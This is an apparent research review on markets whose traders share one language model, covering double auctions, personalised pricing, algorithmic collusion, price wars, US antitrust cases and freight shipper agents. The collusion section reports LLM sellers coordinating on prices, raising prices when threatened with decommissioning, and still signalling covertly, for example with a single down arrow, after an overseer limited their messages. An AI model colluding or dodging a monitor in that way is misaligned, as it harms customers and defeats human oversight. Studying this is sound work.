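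These results give firms a reason to choose a model by role. Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against each of the three sellers. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher average as a buyer against other companies' models, but only because those models included Qwen3-Max as a seller. Against a Qwen3-Max buyer, GPT-5.2 was the best seller by a small margin. If every firm chose on this basis, all buyers would use Qwen3-Max and all sellers would use GPT-5.2. Each side of the market would then be a monoculture, even though no deal would have the same model on both sides.

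## A double auction with traders from one model

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks at the same time, and a trade occurs when a bid and an ask cross. Most stock and commodity exchanges work this way. All traders see the offers, so a seller who asks too much can lose the sale to a rival, which could not happen in bargaining between just two parties. Economists have run such markets in classrooms since the 1950s, and their results are a human benchmark for markets in which every trader runs on the same model.

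### How a price emerges that nobody knows

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) divided students into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good. Each buyer got a card showing the most they could pay for one unit, and each seller got a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. The students earned no money, but they aimed to beat the number on their own card by as much as possible. For five to ten minutes, anyone could raise a hand and call out an offer or accept someone else's, and each pair that agreed dropped out. When offers stopped leading to trades, the market closed after one or two final calls, then reopened for another round with the same cards.

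The first test had 11 buyers, with limits from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers, with limits from $0.75 up to $3.25. The number of people willing to trade depends on the price:

| Price | Buyers willing | Sellers willing |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 8 | 4 |
| $1.75 | 7 | 5 |
| $2.00 | 6 | 6 |
| $2.25 | 5 | 7 |
| $2.50 | 4 | 8 |

At $1.50, eight buyers compete for four units, so those who would miss out have a reason to bid more. At $2.50, sellers who would miss out have a reason to ask for less. Supply equals demand only at $2.00, so the competitive equilibrium is six trades at that price.

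The buyer with the $3.25 card and the seller with the $0.75 card gain $2.50 between them if they trade, whatever price they agree on. The six equilibrium trades produce gains of $7.50, the most this market can achieve. Efficiency is the share of that maximum that the traders realise. The sixth trade adds nothing because its buyer and seller both have a limit of $2.00. Five trades are therefore enough to reach the maximum if the right people make them. If the $1.75 buyer takes the place of the $3.25 buyer, the market loses $1.50, or 20% of the maximum.

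Over five rounds, the students' average price moved from $1.80 to $2.03. Smith's measure of dispersion, the typical distance of prices from the equilibrium as a percentage of the equilibrium price, fell from 11.8 to 3.5, or from about 24 cents to 7. In the last round, the six buyers and six sellers who should trade at equilibrium were the only ones who did, so they realised the full $7.50 in possible gains from trade. No student knew that $2.00 was the equilibrium price, not even the two who had it on their cards.

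The traders in this market have private values, meaning the good is worth something different to each of them and each knows their own value. A shared model therefore can't make them all misjudge what the good is worth, as it could with the bakery's van, and can only make them bargain in the same way.

### The same market with language models

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, repeated the first test with GPT-4, now a very old model, and the prices did not converge. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tried again with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 22 traders in a market ran on the same model, and each model had ten runs of five rounds.

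On each turn, a program picked a random agent that had not yet traded and gave it the chance to make an offer. A new bid had to be higher than the best bid so far, and a new ask lower than the best ask. A bid that reached the best ask produced a trade at the asking price, and an ask that reached the best bid produced one at the bid price. A round lasted up to 300 turns. Each agent was given its own limit, the best bid and ask, and the history of all offers, with instructions to maximise profit and never trade beyond its limit.

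| Traders | Trades per round | Average price, first and last round | Dispersion, first and last round | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | $2.33, $2.13 | 27.6, 11.7 | 79% to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | $1.94, $2.24 | 24.7, 28.1 | 58% to 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | $2.00, $1.82 | 20.1, 15.6 | 36% to 67% |
| Smith's students | 5 to 7 | $1.80, $2.03 | 11.8, 3.5 | 100% in the last round |

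Only GPT-5.4 mini's markets improved steadily, and after five rounds their prices were still about as scattered as the students' prices had been in their first round. The student figures come from a single group, but prices also became less scattered over time in nearly all of Smith's other tests.

The average price was a poor guide to how well these markets worked. In their first round, GPT-5.4's agents traded at an average of exactly $2.00, which on its own would suggest that the market was working well, but they realised only 47% of the possible gains.

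### Why so few trades happened

Most agents improved on the best offer by a single cent. This makes sense for one trader, who gets the best offer while giving up almost no profit. But GPT-5.4's buyers and sellers kept doing it until the gap between bid and ask had nearly closed or, often, until the round ended. Six trades in 300 turns leave an average of 50 turns per trade. If the gap reopens after every trade, one-cent moves can close it by at most 50 cents in that time, and opening offers can easily be further apart.

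Longer rounds might therefore have produced more trades, as Struski and colleagues accept. They reply that a slow market is also worse, because its prices are unreliable until it settles. The comparison with the students still seems a little unfair. Smith made final calls to warn the students that time was running out, whereas the agents were told that offers were capped but not what the cap was. Traders have less reason to compromise when they don't know that the market is about to close.

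When a seller made the first offer, GPT-5.4's buyers almost always started by bidding exactly their own limits, which left them no profit. Sellers did the same when a buyer made the first offer. The other side still generally didn't accept, and kept changing its own offers by a cent.

### What random traders have that GPT-5.4 lacked

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Gode and Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces their results for five markets. When the programs could offer any price, efficiency ranged from 49% to 90%. When no buyer could bid above its value and no seller could ask below its cost, efficiency rose to 97–99.9%. Human traders in the same markets achieved 90–100%.

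Smith's cards help explain why this works. Suppose the best ask is $2.00. A buyer with a limit of $3.25 who bids at random between zero and that limit will reach the ask 38% of the time. A buyer with a limit of $2.25 will reach it 11% of the time, and one with a limit of $1.75 never will. The buyers with the most to gain are therefore the most likely to trade, even though they all bid at random. A GPT-5.4 agent with the $3.25 limit could make $1.25 by accepting the ask, but would usually raise the best bid by a cent instead.

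Struski and colleagues had already told their agents not to trade at a loss, the only restriction that Gode and Sunder's programs needed. GPT-5.4's agents seem to have lacked the willingness to take a good deal when one was available. Random traders take such deals by chance. Intelligence doesn't guarantee this willingness and may even reduce it, because a trader that understands the value of waiting is more tempted to wait. The smallest model did best, which fits this explanation, though Struski and colleagues did not design their experiment to test the effect of model size.

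Readiness to trade is not enough for price discovery, however. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat point out that the random traders' prices never settled. Round after round, the typical spread of their prices was about five times that of human traders' prices. Programs that used past offers to estimate which prices others would accept, then chose the most profitable offer based on those estimates, came close to the human results. Gjerstad and Shachat also argue that Gode and Sunder gave the market too much credit, because refusing to trade at a loss is the traders' choice. No real exchange could enforce it, since an exchange doesn't know what the good is worth to each buyer.

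Gode and Sunder's random traders drew new offers after every trade. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, avoiding losses no longer ensures high efficiency if the old offers stay in place. Struski and colleagues' market keeps a standing list of offers, so random traders might do worse there than in the 1993 experiment. Running random traders under that market's rules would take little computing power and would give a fairer benchmark.

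### How much depends on the rules

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) draws the usual lesson from Smith and from Gode and Sunder that a market's structure matters more than its traders' sophistication. It adds that good rules matter even more when the traders are software with opaque strategies. Struski and colleagues' results complicate this view, because efficiency under identical rules ranged from 36% to 91%, depending on the model.

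Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, varied both the rules and the model. Each market had four buyers and four sellers, all on one model. In a call market, they submitted sealed offers, and a program then matched the highest bids with the lowest asks all at once. In a continuous double auction, each agent had one turn per round, in random order, to accept an offer, make one or pass. Efficiency was as follows:

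| Model | Call market | Continuous double auction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 35% |

The call market was better for three of the models and worse for Claude. If an exchange's traders all use the same model, the exchange may be able to change its rules to compensate for how that model trades. But it would have to know which model they use, and the new rules could make results worse if the traders switched to another.

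GPT-5's 89% in the continuous auction is also far above anything GPT-5.4 achieved in Struski and colleagues' version. This may be partly because agents with only one turn per round can't move their prices closer together a cent at a time. The markets also differed in size and other details, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Whether sharing a model was to blame

Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) note in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* that each of Struski and colleagues' markets contained a single model. So the GPT-5.4 market differs from Smith's classroom both because its traders are language models and because they are all the same model. A market of 22 different models that were all equally stubborn might trade just as little.

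Suppose a buyer and a seller can gain $1 between them by trading, and each has a minimum share of that gain below which it won't trade. They trade only if the two minimums add up to no more than 100%. Two copies of a model with a 60% minimum therefore never trade. Replacing one copy with a rival model whose minimum is 55% doesn't change that. Replacing it with one whose minimum is 30% makes a trade possible, and the side with the 60% minimum then gets most of the gain. Sharing a model is harmful in this example if the model's minimum is above 50% and the alternative's is low enough to bring the total to 100% or less. If the shared model's minimum is 50% or less, its copies always trade.

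GPT-5.4 mini's results hint that differences between the two sides help. Its markets made the most trades, and its buyers were more flexible than its sellers. Over 90% of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of the buyers' were larger than 25 cents. The sellers mostly waited for the gap to close, but the buyers would accept when it was still around 25 cents. This flexibility probably cost the buyers money, as the average price was above $2.00 in every round. Since the two sides had mirror-image limits, the imbalance must come from how the model plays each role, much like the uneven splits that Liang and Xu found between copies.

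Gemini 3.1 Pro fits the pattern less well. Its agents accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, yet they made only 3.3 trades in their worst round. Stubbornness therefore can't fully explain the lost trades, and three models are too few to establish what else matters.

Much simpler programs provide better evidence that a shared habit can stop a market. Starting in 1990, Miller, Palmer and Rust ran double auction tournaments at the Santa Fe Institute in which researchers' programs traded with one another. The mixed field usually converged to the equilibrium, with nearly 100% efficiency. The winning program waited while others negotiated, then took the deal once the bid and ask were close. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes later experiments in which successful strategies became more common over time, and this one performed badly once most traders used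 it.

Posada and López-Paredes (2008), in *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, varied the share of such waiting traders in simulated markets with ten buyers and ten sellers. Prices converged as long as fewer than half the traders waited. If everyone waits, nobody makes an offer to accept, so no trade takes place and nobody profits. When only the buyers waited, trade continued, but the buyers took the sellers' gains. Smith had seen something similar in a test where only sellers could make offers. Prices soon fell below the equilibrium and stayed there.

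Waiting traders earned more than the others in every mixed population. When Posada and López-Paredes let traders copy whichever strategy had been most profitable, most of them ended up waiting, and prices failed to converge. Prices did converge when traders instead chose a strategy based on their own past trades. GPT-5.4's agents are not quite like these programs, because they do make offers, though reluctantly. But the programs show that a strategy that benefits each trader can harm the market when most traders use it, so the shared model is a plausible cause of GPT-5.4's poor results.

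### Newer models and mixed markets

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler double auction and includes several more capable models released since Struski and colleagues' tests, such as GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one final, sealed offer. A program pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its bid and ask, until the program reaches a pair whose bid is below its ask and stops matching.

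The main question was how much the agents should know about one another. In one condition, each agent knew its own value or cost and how the buyers and the sellers ranked. In another, it also knew everyone's exact values and costs. When all traders in a market used the same model, the extra information lowered Grok 4.7's efficiency from 97.4% to 62.1% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 94.6% to 64.1%. The agents could still have achieved over 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded. But sellers who knew how much buyers could pay asked for more, most models' buyers offered less, and many bids no longer reached the asks. These newer models can therefore fail much as GPT-5.4 did, by holding out for too much, although they did well when they had less information.

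Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears in both studies, achieved 97% in the sealed auction when agents knew only the rankings and 78% when they knew the exact figures. In Struski and colleagues' market it achieved 58% to 83%, a weakness that evidently depends on the setting.

Erdogan and colleagues also ran markets with two models, using all six pairings of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Exact information reduced average efficiency in every pairing, by between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points. For GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 5, the loss was between 8 and 13 points, depending on how profitable the trades in the market were. Markets with only GPT-5.1 had lost about 8 points and those with only Claude Sonnet 5 less than 2, so mixing the two gave no protection. This is good evidence that shared models are not the only cause of the problem, but it concerns only the harm done by extra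 information. A market can lose more efficiency from disclosure than another and still be more efficient overall. Traders also made only a single sealed offer, so they could not move gradually towards a deal or learn from earlier rounds.

No one seems to have tested either the newest models or mixed populations in a continuous auction like Smith's. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) compared single-model with mixed markets, but for an asset whose price every trader had to forecast. The missing experiment would run GPT-5.4 on both sides, then on only the buyers' side and then only the sellers' side, with Gemini 3.1 Pro opposite, and finally split both sides between the two models. If the number of trades rose sharply whenever GPT-5.4 faced a different model, that would be strong evidence that the shared habit was the problem.

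Such an experiment would have to record which agents traded, because equal numbers of agents don't produce equal numbers of orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay simulated stock markets with five agents from each of three small open-weight models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. When a company's layoff announcement included an explanation instead of just the facts, the Mistral agents' share of that round's orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. In a market split between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini's agents would probably accept most of the offers, since they will close a much wider gap than GPT-5.4's.

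## Competing sellers who share a pricing model

Sellers who let the same model set their prices may stop undercutting each other without agreeing to. In most research on this risk, only the sellers share a model, and their customers are simple programs or terms in a formula.

### Firms that misjudge the same customers

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell the same product at a full price or a discount. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict whether a customer would pay the full price, then charges the full price if the prediction is yes and offers the discount if it is no.

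Suppose two taxi apps serve 50 business travellers, who would each pay $30 for a ride, and 50 students, who would pay $10 but not $30. Rides cost the firms nothing to provide, and each firm's algorithm classifies 80% of each group correctly. A business traveller who gets two different offers takes the cheaper one 90% of the time and otherwise doesn't bother to compare. The average results are:

| | Independent mistakes | Shared algorithm |
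|---|---|---|
| Business travellers who pay $30 | 33.6 | 40 |
| Business travellers who pay $10 | 16.4 | 10 |
| Students who pay $10 | 48 | 40 |
| Students who get no ride | 2 | 10 |
| Firms' combined profit | $1,652 | $1,700 |

When the algorithms make independent mistakes, 16 business travellers get an offer of $30 from one firm and $10 from the other, which has mistaken them for students. Most of them take the $10 ride. A student whom one firm overcharges can usually ride with the other. When the firms share an algorithm, both offer each customer the same price, so they overcharge the same ten students, who have no cheaper alternative.

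In this model, firms compete only because their algorithms make mistakes. Firms with perfect algorithms would charge every business traveller $30, whether or not they shared an algorithm. Jo and colleagues proved that consumers are always worse off when the algorithms' errors are more correlated, provided that each firm does best by following its algorithm. If the full price is only slightly higher than the discounted price, or much higher, firms ignore their algorithms and charge everyone the same.

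The firms don't always gain. In the example, sharing an algorithm earns them $128 more from business travellers, but they lose $80 from the eight extra students who stay at home. Let H be the profit on a full-price sale, L the profit on a discounted one and q the share of customers who would pay the full price. Let s be the chance that such a customer pays it even though the other firm is cheaper. Firms then gain from correlated errors if

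q(1−2s)(H−L) > (1−q)L

The left side reflects the extra money from customers who would pay the full price, and the right side reflects the lost sales to everyone else. In the example, the firms gain if s is below 25%. They gain most when s is 0, so customers who compare prices carefully give firms the strongest reason to share an algorithm. Even then, firms gain only if qH is greater than L, meaning a monopolist would earn more by charging everyone the full price than by giving everyone the discount.

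Firms may accept a less accurate algorithm to share it. In the example, two independent algorithms would have to be right about 83% of the time to earn the firms as much as a shared one that is right 80% of the time. With other settings, Jo and colleagues found that firms would prefer a shared algorithm with 60% accuracy to independent ones with over 70%. However, if the independent algorithms are more accurate, neither firm gains by being the only one to switch, so both could easily keep their independent algorithms.

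Jo and colleagues also tested the idea on US census data from California. Two simulated firms each trained an algorithm on different people's records to predict who earned over $50,000, a proxy for willingness to pay. Each firm could use random forests or logistic regression, which was less accurate but made errors that were more alike across the two firms. When customers were price-sensitive and the full price was much higher than the discount, both firms earned more if both used logistic regression.

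The census test used real data but simulated prices and competition, and the model fixes both prices in advance. Real firms could change the size of the discount once they noticed that their rival was making the same offers. However, the firms in the test used different algorithms and different training records, so similar errors are enough to cause the problem. Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so sellers that use different providers may still overcharge some of the same people.

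### A shared model that learns from both sellers

Cao and Hu (2026), in *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, describe a different mechanism, in which a shared model learns to recommend high prices. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 if both price high and 2 if both price low. If only one prices low, it earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Each seller earns more by pricing low, whatever its rival does, so independent sellers would both price low and earn 2.

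Both sellers now follow recommendations from one model. In each round the model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which the sellers can't see. Its propensity is the probability of the high-price mode. Its output fidelity is the probability that a seller's recommendation matches the mode, and mismatches occur independently for the two sellers. The provider periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results. Retraining raises the propensity if sellers who received high recommendations earned more on average than those who received low ones, and lowers it if they earned less.

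This comparison is misleading because a seller who gets a high recommendation usually has a rival who gets the same one. At a propensity of 50% and a fidelity of 90%, sellers who price high earn 2.73 on average and those who price low earn 2.27. High prices look better, but any single seller would have earned more by ignoring a high recommendation. At a fidelity of 70%, the recommendations differ more often, so rivals more often undercut sellers who price high. Those sellers then earn 2.37 on average, compared with 2.63 for those who price low, so retraining pushes prices down.

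In the general version, each seller earns 2r if both price high, where r is between 1 and 2, and 2 if both price low. If they differ, the high-priced seller earns r and the other 2 + r. High prices can be stable only if fidelity is above

½(1 + √((2−r)/r))

The example has an r of 1.5, so the threshold is about 79%. The propensity always falls to zero if fidelity is below the threshold, but otherwise the result depends on where the propensity starts. At a fidelity of 85%, a model that starts with a propensity below about 15% ends up recommending low prices, while one that starts higher settles at a propensity of about 85%. Each seller then prices high about 74% of the time, and the occasional low prices make the pattern harder for a regulator to detect. If fidelity is perfect, the sellers always match, and the model moves to high prices from any starting propensity between 0 and 1.

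The results assume that the provider retrains on a large amount of data. With less data, chance can push the model out of the high-price pattern. In Cao and Hu's simulations at 85% fidelity and an initial propensity of 50%, only 15% of runs ended with high prices when the model updated after every round, compared with all runs when it updated after every 64 rounds.

Cao and Hu argue that ordinary business practice raises the risk. Companies want consistent prices, so they reduce the randomness in a model's answers, which raises fidelity. Using different providers, adding noise or sometimes overruling the model makes the market more competitive.

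The hidden mode is a doubtful assumption. Two separate requests to a real language model don't share a random draw, so the sellers would match only if the model responded the same way to something in both requests, such as the season or recent prices. Retraining on sellers' profits is also uncertain. Cao and Hu point to AI companies that collect users' conversations, but two of their three examples concern general user settings, and the third is a programme that developers choose to join. The theory fits better where one company supplies the pricing model and sees the sales. Cao and Hu mention that Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, already gives sellers price recommendations from a language model.

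### Experiments with language models as sellers

Language models can also reach high prices without retraining. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents quickly settled above competitive prices on their own, partly to avoid starting a price war. Small changes in the wording of their instructions strongly affected how far above competitive levels the prices settled. According to Cao and Hu, GPT-4 agents needed about 100 rounds in these experiments, while older learning algorithms needed hundreds of thousands or more.

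Prices may stay high even when sellers use different models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairing a large model with a smaller one did not reliably lower prices. The pairing could help keep them high, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) used language models for both buyers and sellers. Five companies sold metal in lots that cost them $80 each, and five others bought lots worth $100 each to them. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could post one offer. A program then matched the offers and set prices at the midpoint, as in Erdogan and colleagues' auction. Unless stated otherwise, all the agents ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, and sellers could message one another.

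The researchers switched off the sellers' messages in some sessions and changed the sellers' models in others. In a third set, they added either a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with thin profit margins, or an overseer that read the sellers' messages and could limit them to five characters.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
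| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and a threat from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and a threat | $96.16 | $450 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers, mixed buyers | $91.44 | $603 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, mixed buyers | $88.63 | $536 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers, mixed buyers | $89.37 | $638 |

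The threat had by far the largest effect on prices, and the overseer barely offset it. Messages made sellers coordinate more, as measured by another model's scores of their written plans. Even after the overseer restricted their messages, some sellers kept sending signals such as a single down arrow. But high asking prices reduced their sales, so sellers often earned less when they coordinated more.

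Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers using different models can be at least as prone to collude as sellers sharing one. In their experiment, the mixed group made the most profit, but the differences were well within the margin of error. Its average price was between those of the two single-model groups, and about a dollar below the price expected from its three-to-two mix of models. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that sharing a model matters in itself. Which model the sellers used may have mattered more, since those using Claude were more willing to compromise.

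Prices are weak evidence of collusion here, and the messages and written plans are better. The researchers treat any price above $90 as higher than competition would produce, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. A price of $96 could just mean that the sellers bargained harder.

Most evidence from real markets concerns older software. Cao and Hu cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose by 28% in local markets with two stations once both had adopted algorithmic pricing. The risk is therefore more than theoretical, but the study doesn't separate the effect of sharing an algorithm from the effect of using one at all.

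### Price wars

Sellers that use the same model can also compete too hard. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers, simulated by simple programs, arrived each day, looked at a few firms' prices and bought from the cheapest. A firm with an equal share of the customers would have had to charge about $1.33 to break even.

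When each customer compared three firms, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Gemini's firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Most of them failed, and the survivor then raised its price. Customers paid low prices at first, but later paid more than they did in Claude's stable market. GPT-5.4's markets were similar.

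Karten and colleagues then told some or all of the firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When three of the five firms had this instruction, more than 80% of Gemini's and GPT-5.4's firms still went bankrupt. When all five had it, Gemini's rate fell to 7%. Letting customers compare all five firms made the price wars worse, and over 65% of firms failed with every model even when all five had the instruction.

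Training kept the market stable better than instructions did. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for this purpose and placed it among copies of the untrained version. None of the ordinary competitors survived before the training, but 68% did afterwards, because the trained firms no longer joined in the undercutting.

The bankruptcy rates are probably higher than they would be in a real market, because the simulation taxed 5% of each firm's cash every day, which left firms with small reserves. Each figure also comes from only three runs. Karten and colleagues didn't mix the three leading models in one market, so the crashes could result from how Gemini and GPT-5.4 set prices rather than from all the firms pricing the same way. If so, a shared model could lead to either high prices or ruinously low ones, depending on the model.

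### What competition law covers

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows them to set the same price independently. The main legal question about shared pricing tools is therefore what counts as an agreement.

The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government accused it of using landlords' confidential data to help their competitors set rents. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) requires RealPage to stop using other owners' confidential data when its software calculates a rent. RealPage may still train models on such data, within limits, if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. It may not pay or pressure landlords to accept its recommendations. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ,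 states gets final approval* (2026) reports that a court approved the deal in May, but describes the approval as final in the headline and preliminary in the summary.

A separate settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge deals more directly with shared models. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, would forbid Willow Bridge to agree with other landlords, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product. Willow Bridge could still use RealPage's software if it met the terms of RealPage's own settlement. Many landlords could therefore lawfully use the same product, as long as they chose it separately and it didn't pool their recent confidential data.

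Renters also sued RealPage and dozens of landlords. In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee had given final approval to settlements worth nearly $360 million. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court has not decided who was right. The settlements therefore don't establish that sharing the software was illegal.

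Hotels won a similar case, Gibson, in the federal appeals court for the western states. They had licensed the same pricing software and followed its recommendations most of the time, though they were free not to. In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong and the Justice Department's stricter approach is right.

California has gone further than federal law. Since January 2026, the state's *AB 325* has made it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing anyone to adopt such an algorithm's recommended price. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, an algorithm is common if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data. Hovenkamp believes that Gibson would have had the opposite outcome under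 this law. That seems uncertain, since coercion would be hard to show when the hotels could reject the recommendations.

Two shops that separately rent the same general-purpose language model, and give it only their own data, would probably break none of these rules. Jo and colleagues describe a mechanism that requires only similar mistakes, with no exchange of data and no agreement. They suggest that courts could treat a firm's deliberate choice of a less accurate algorithm to match a competitor as evidence of collusion, but this would help only if someone could prove why the firm chose it. Cao and Hu's mechanism is closer to what the RealPage settlement restricts, because the shared model trains on both sellers' results, but that settlement binds only one company in one industry.

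### When the buyers' agents use the sellers' model

Customers with their own agents would probably compare prices more thoroughly, whatever model the agents ran on. In the taxi example, if every business traveller had an agent that always took the cheaper offer, the firms would gain $80 rather than $48 by sharing an algorithm. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, more comparison led to more bankruptcies. Shopping agents could therefore push sellers towards either matching prices or price wars. They would still save their owners money as long as sellers' prices differed and the sellers stayed in business.

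Much less is known about what happens when buyers' agents share the sellers' model. In most of Agrawal and colleagues' conditions, buyers and sellers both ran on GPT-4.1, and prices still reached $96 when the sellers were under threat. But no otherwise identical sessions used a different model for the buyers. The results from sessions that varied the sellers' models combine GPT-4.1 and Claude buyers, so they can't show whether buyers did better or worse against their own model.

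The closest thing to a direct test is a second simulation by Karten and colleagues, in which 12 agents sold used cars to 12 others. The sellers all ran on Gemini 3 Flash. One dishonest seller controlled up to nine of the 12 seller identities and used them to advertise poor cars as good ones. With nine identities, it took between 10% and 17% of revenue, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers running on Gemini bought fewer of these cars than buyers running on Claude or GPT. If Gemini's buyers had favoured Gemini's writing, as some models favour résumés they wrote themselves, they should have bought more.

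This is encouraging, but Gemini may simply be a more cautious buyer. To find out, researchers would need to vary the sellers' model too and see whether buyers did unusually well or badly when both sides used the same one. Liang and Xu ran this kind of test on bargaining agents, but no one seems to have run it on a market with several competing sellers. It could also show whether buyers benefit from using the sellers' pricing model. A buyer's agent running on that model could check what prices it would set for various customers, then avoid revealing the details that raise the price.

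## Freight buyers whose agents choose the same carrier

A trucking company with room for three loads a day can't serve thirty customers, so freight buyers lose out if their agents all choose the same carrier. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market where this can happen in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. Language models acted for fifty shippers, which are firms with goods to move, and chose among twenty carriers that followed fixed rules. No people took part, so the paper compares the language models with shippers that chose at random or ranked the carriers by a formula.

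### How the market works

Each shipper had to send one load a day for thirty days. Its agent saw a list of carriers in random order, with each carrier's price, customer rating, daily capacity and specialist expertise score. The agent also saw a summary of its last five shipments and had a priority, such as low cost or reliability. It then named three carriers in order of preference. The platform offered the load to each in turn until one had room. If all three were full, the load went undelivered and the shipper bore a delay cost. Total capacity was 30% above expected demand, but a typical carrier could take only about three average loads a day.

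Carriers changed their prices daily:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (D − 1)]

D is the tonnage offered to the carrier that day, including loads it turned away, divided by its capacity. A carrier offered twice its capacity therefore raised its price by 10%. Prices could not go above 1.5 per ton per unit of distance. On the same scale, a delivery was worth 1.2 to the shipper, and a failed one cost the shipper 0.3.

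Each delivery earned a good review with a probability equal to the carrier's hidden reliability, and the platform displayed each carrier's average review. Reliability had no other effect, so even the least reliable carrier delivered every load it accepted.

### The first day

In the standard version, all fifty agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini and saw all twenty carriers. On the first day, the most popular carrier was the first choice of 14 to 37 agents, depending on the run. The top three carriers together drew 79% of first choices on average.

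Each run had new carriers and a different favourite. For one set of carriers, Ezaki and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three chose the same carrier most often, and it received between 38% and 76% of first choices.

That carrier was the cheapest of the highly reliable established ones, so choosing it was not a mistake in itself, but only a handful of the agents could get it. Human buyers might well have liked the same carrier, though perhaps less uniformly, since language models made much more similar choices than people did in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. The agents also had identical instructions apart from their priorities. Real firms would write their own, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day result as an upper bound.

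### Ratings against prices

After many shippers' agents choose the same carrier, ratings could keep it in the lead, because its work brings in reviews, while a newcomer without reviews may never get the work that would earn them. Rising prices and full trucks could instead push shippers to other carriers.

The second force was much stronger. The top three carriers' share of recent first choices fell to 42% by the end of the month, but was still well above the 18% that random choice produced. In one run, the favourite's price reached the cap within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Shippers instead tried cheap carriers with few or no reviews. One of these had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It then delivered 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84.

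This correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved their surplus, which is the value of deliveries minus prices and delay costs.

Ezaki and colleagues also slowed the price response to a half and a fifth of its normal rate. The favourite lost customers more gradually but ended the month with about the same share, 15–17%. They conclude that demand spread to other carriers because trucks filled up, and that prices affected only how quickly this happened. The test doesn't fully separate the two effects, because even at the slowest rate, a carrier with eight times as much demand as capacity would still raise its price by 14% a day. A run with fixed prices would be more informative.

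The evidence that ratings entrenched any carrier is weak. If ratings had this effect, freezing them at their initial values should have reduced concentration. The top three carriers' final share was 43% with frozen ratings and 46% with live ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The share was also 46% when each carrier's true reliability was displayed. With ten runs of each version, the researchers could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Ratings might also matter more in a market where unreliable carriers lost or delayed goods.

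### Longer lists

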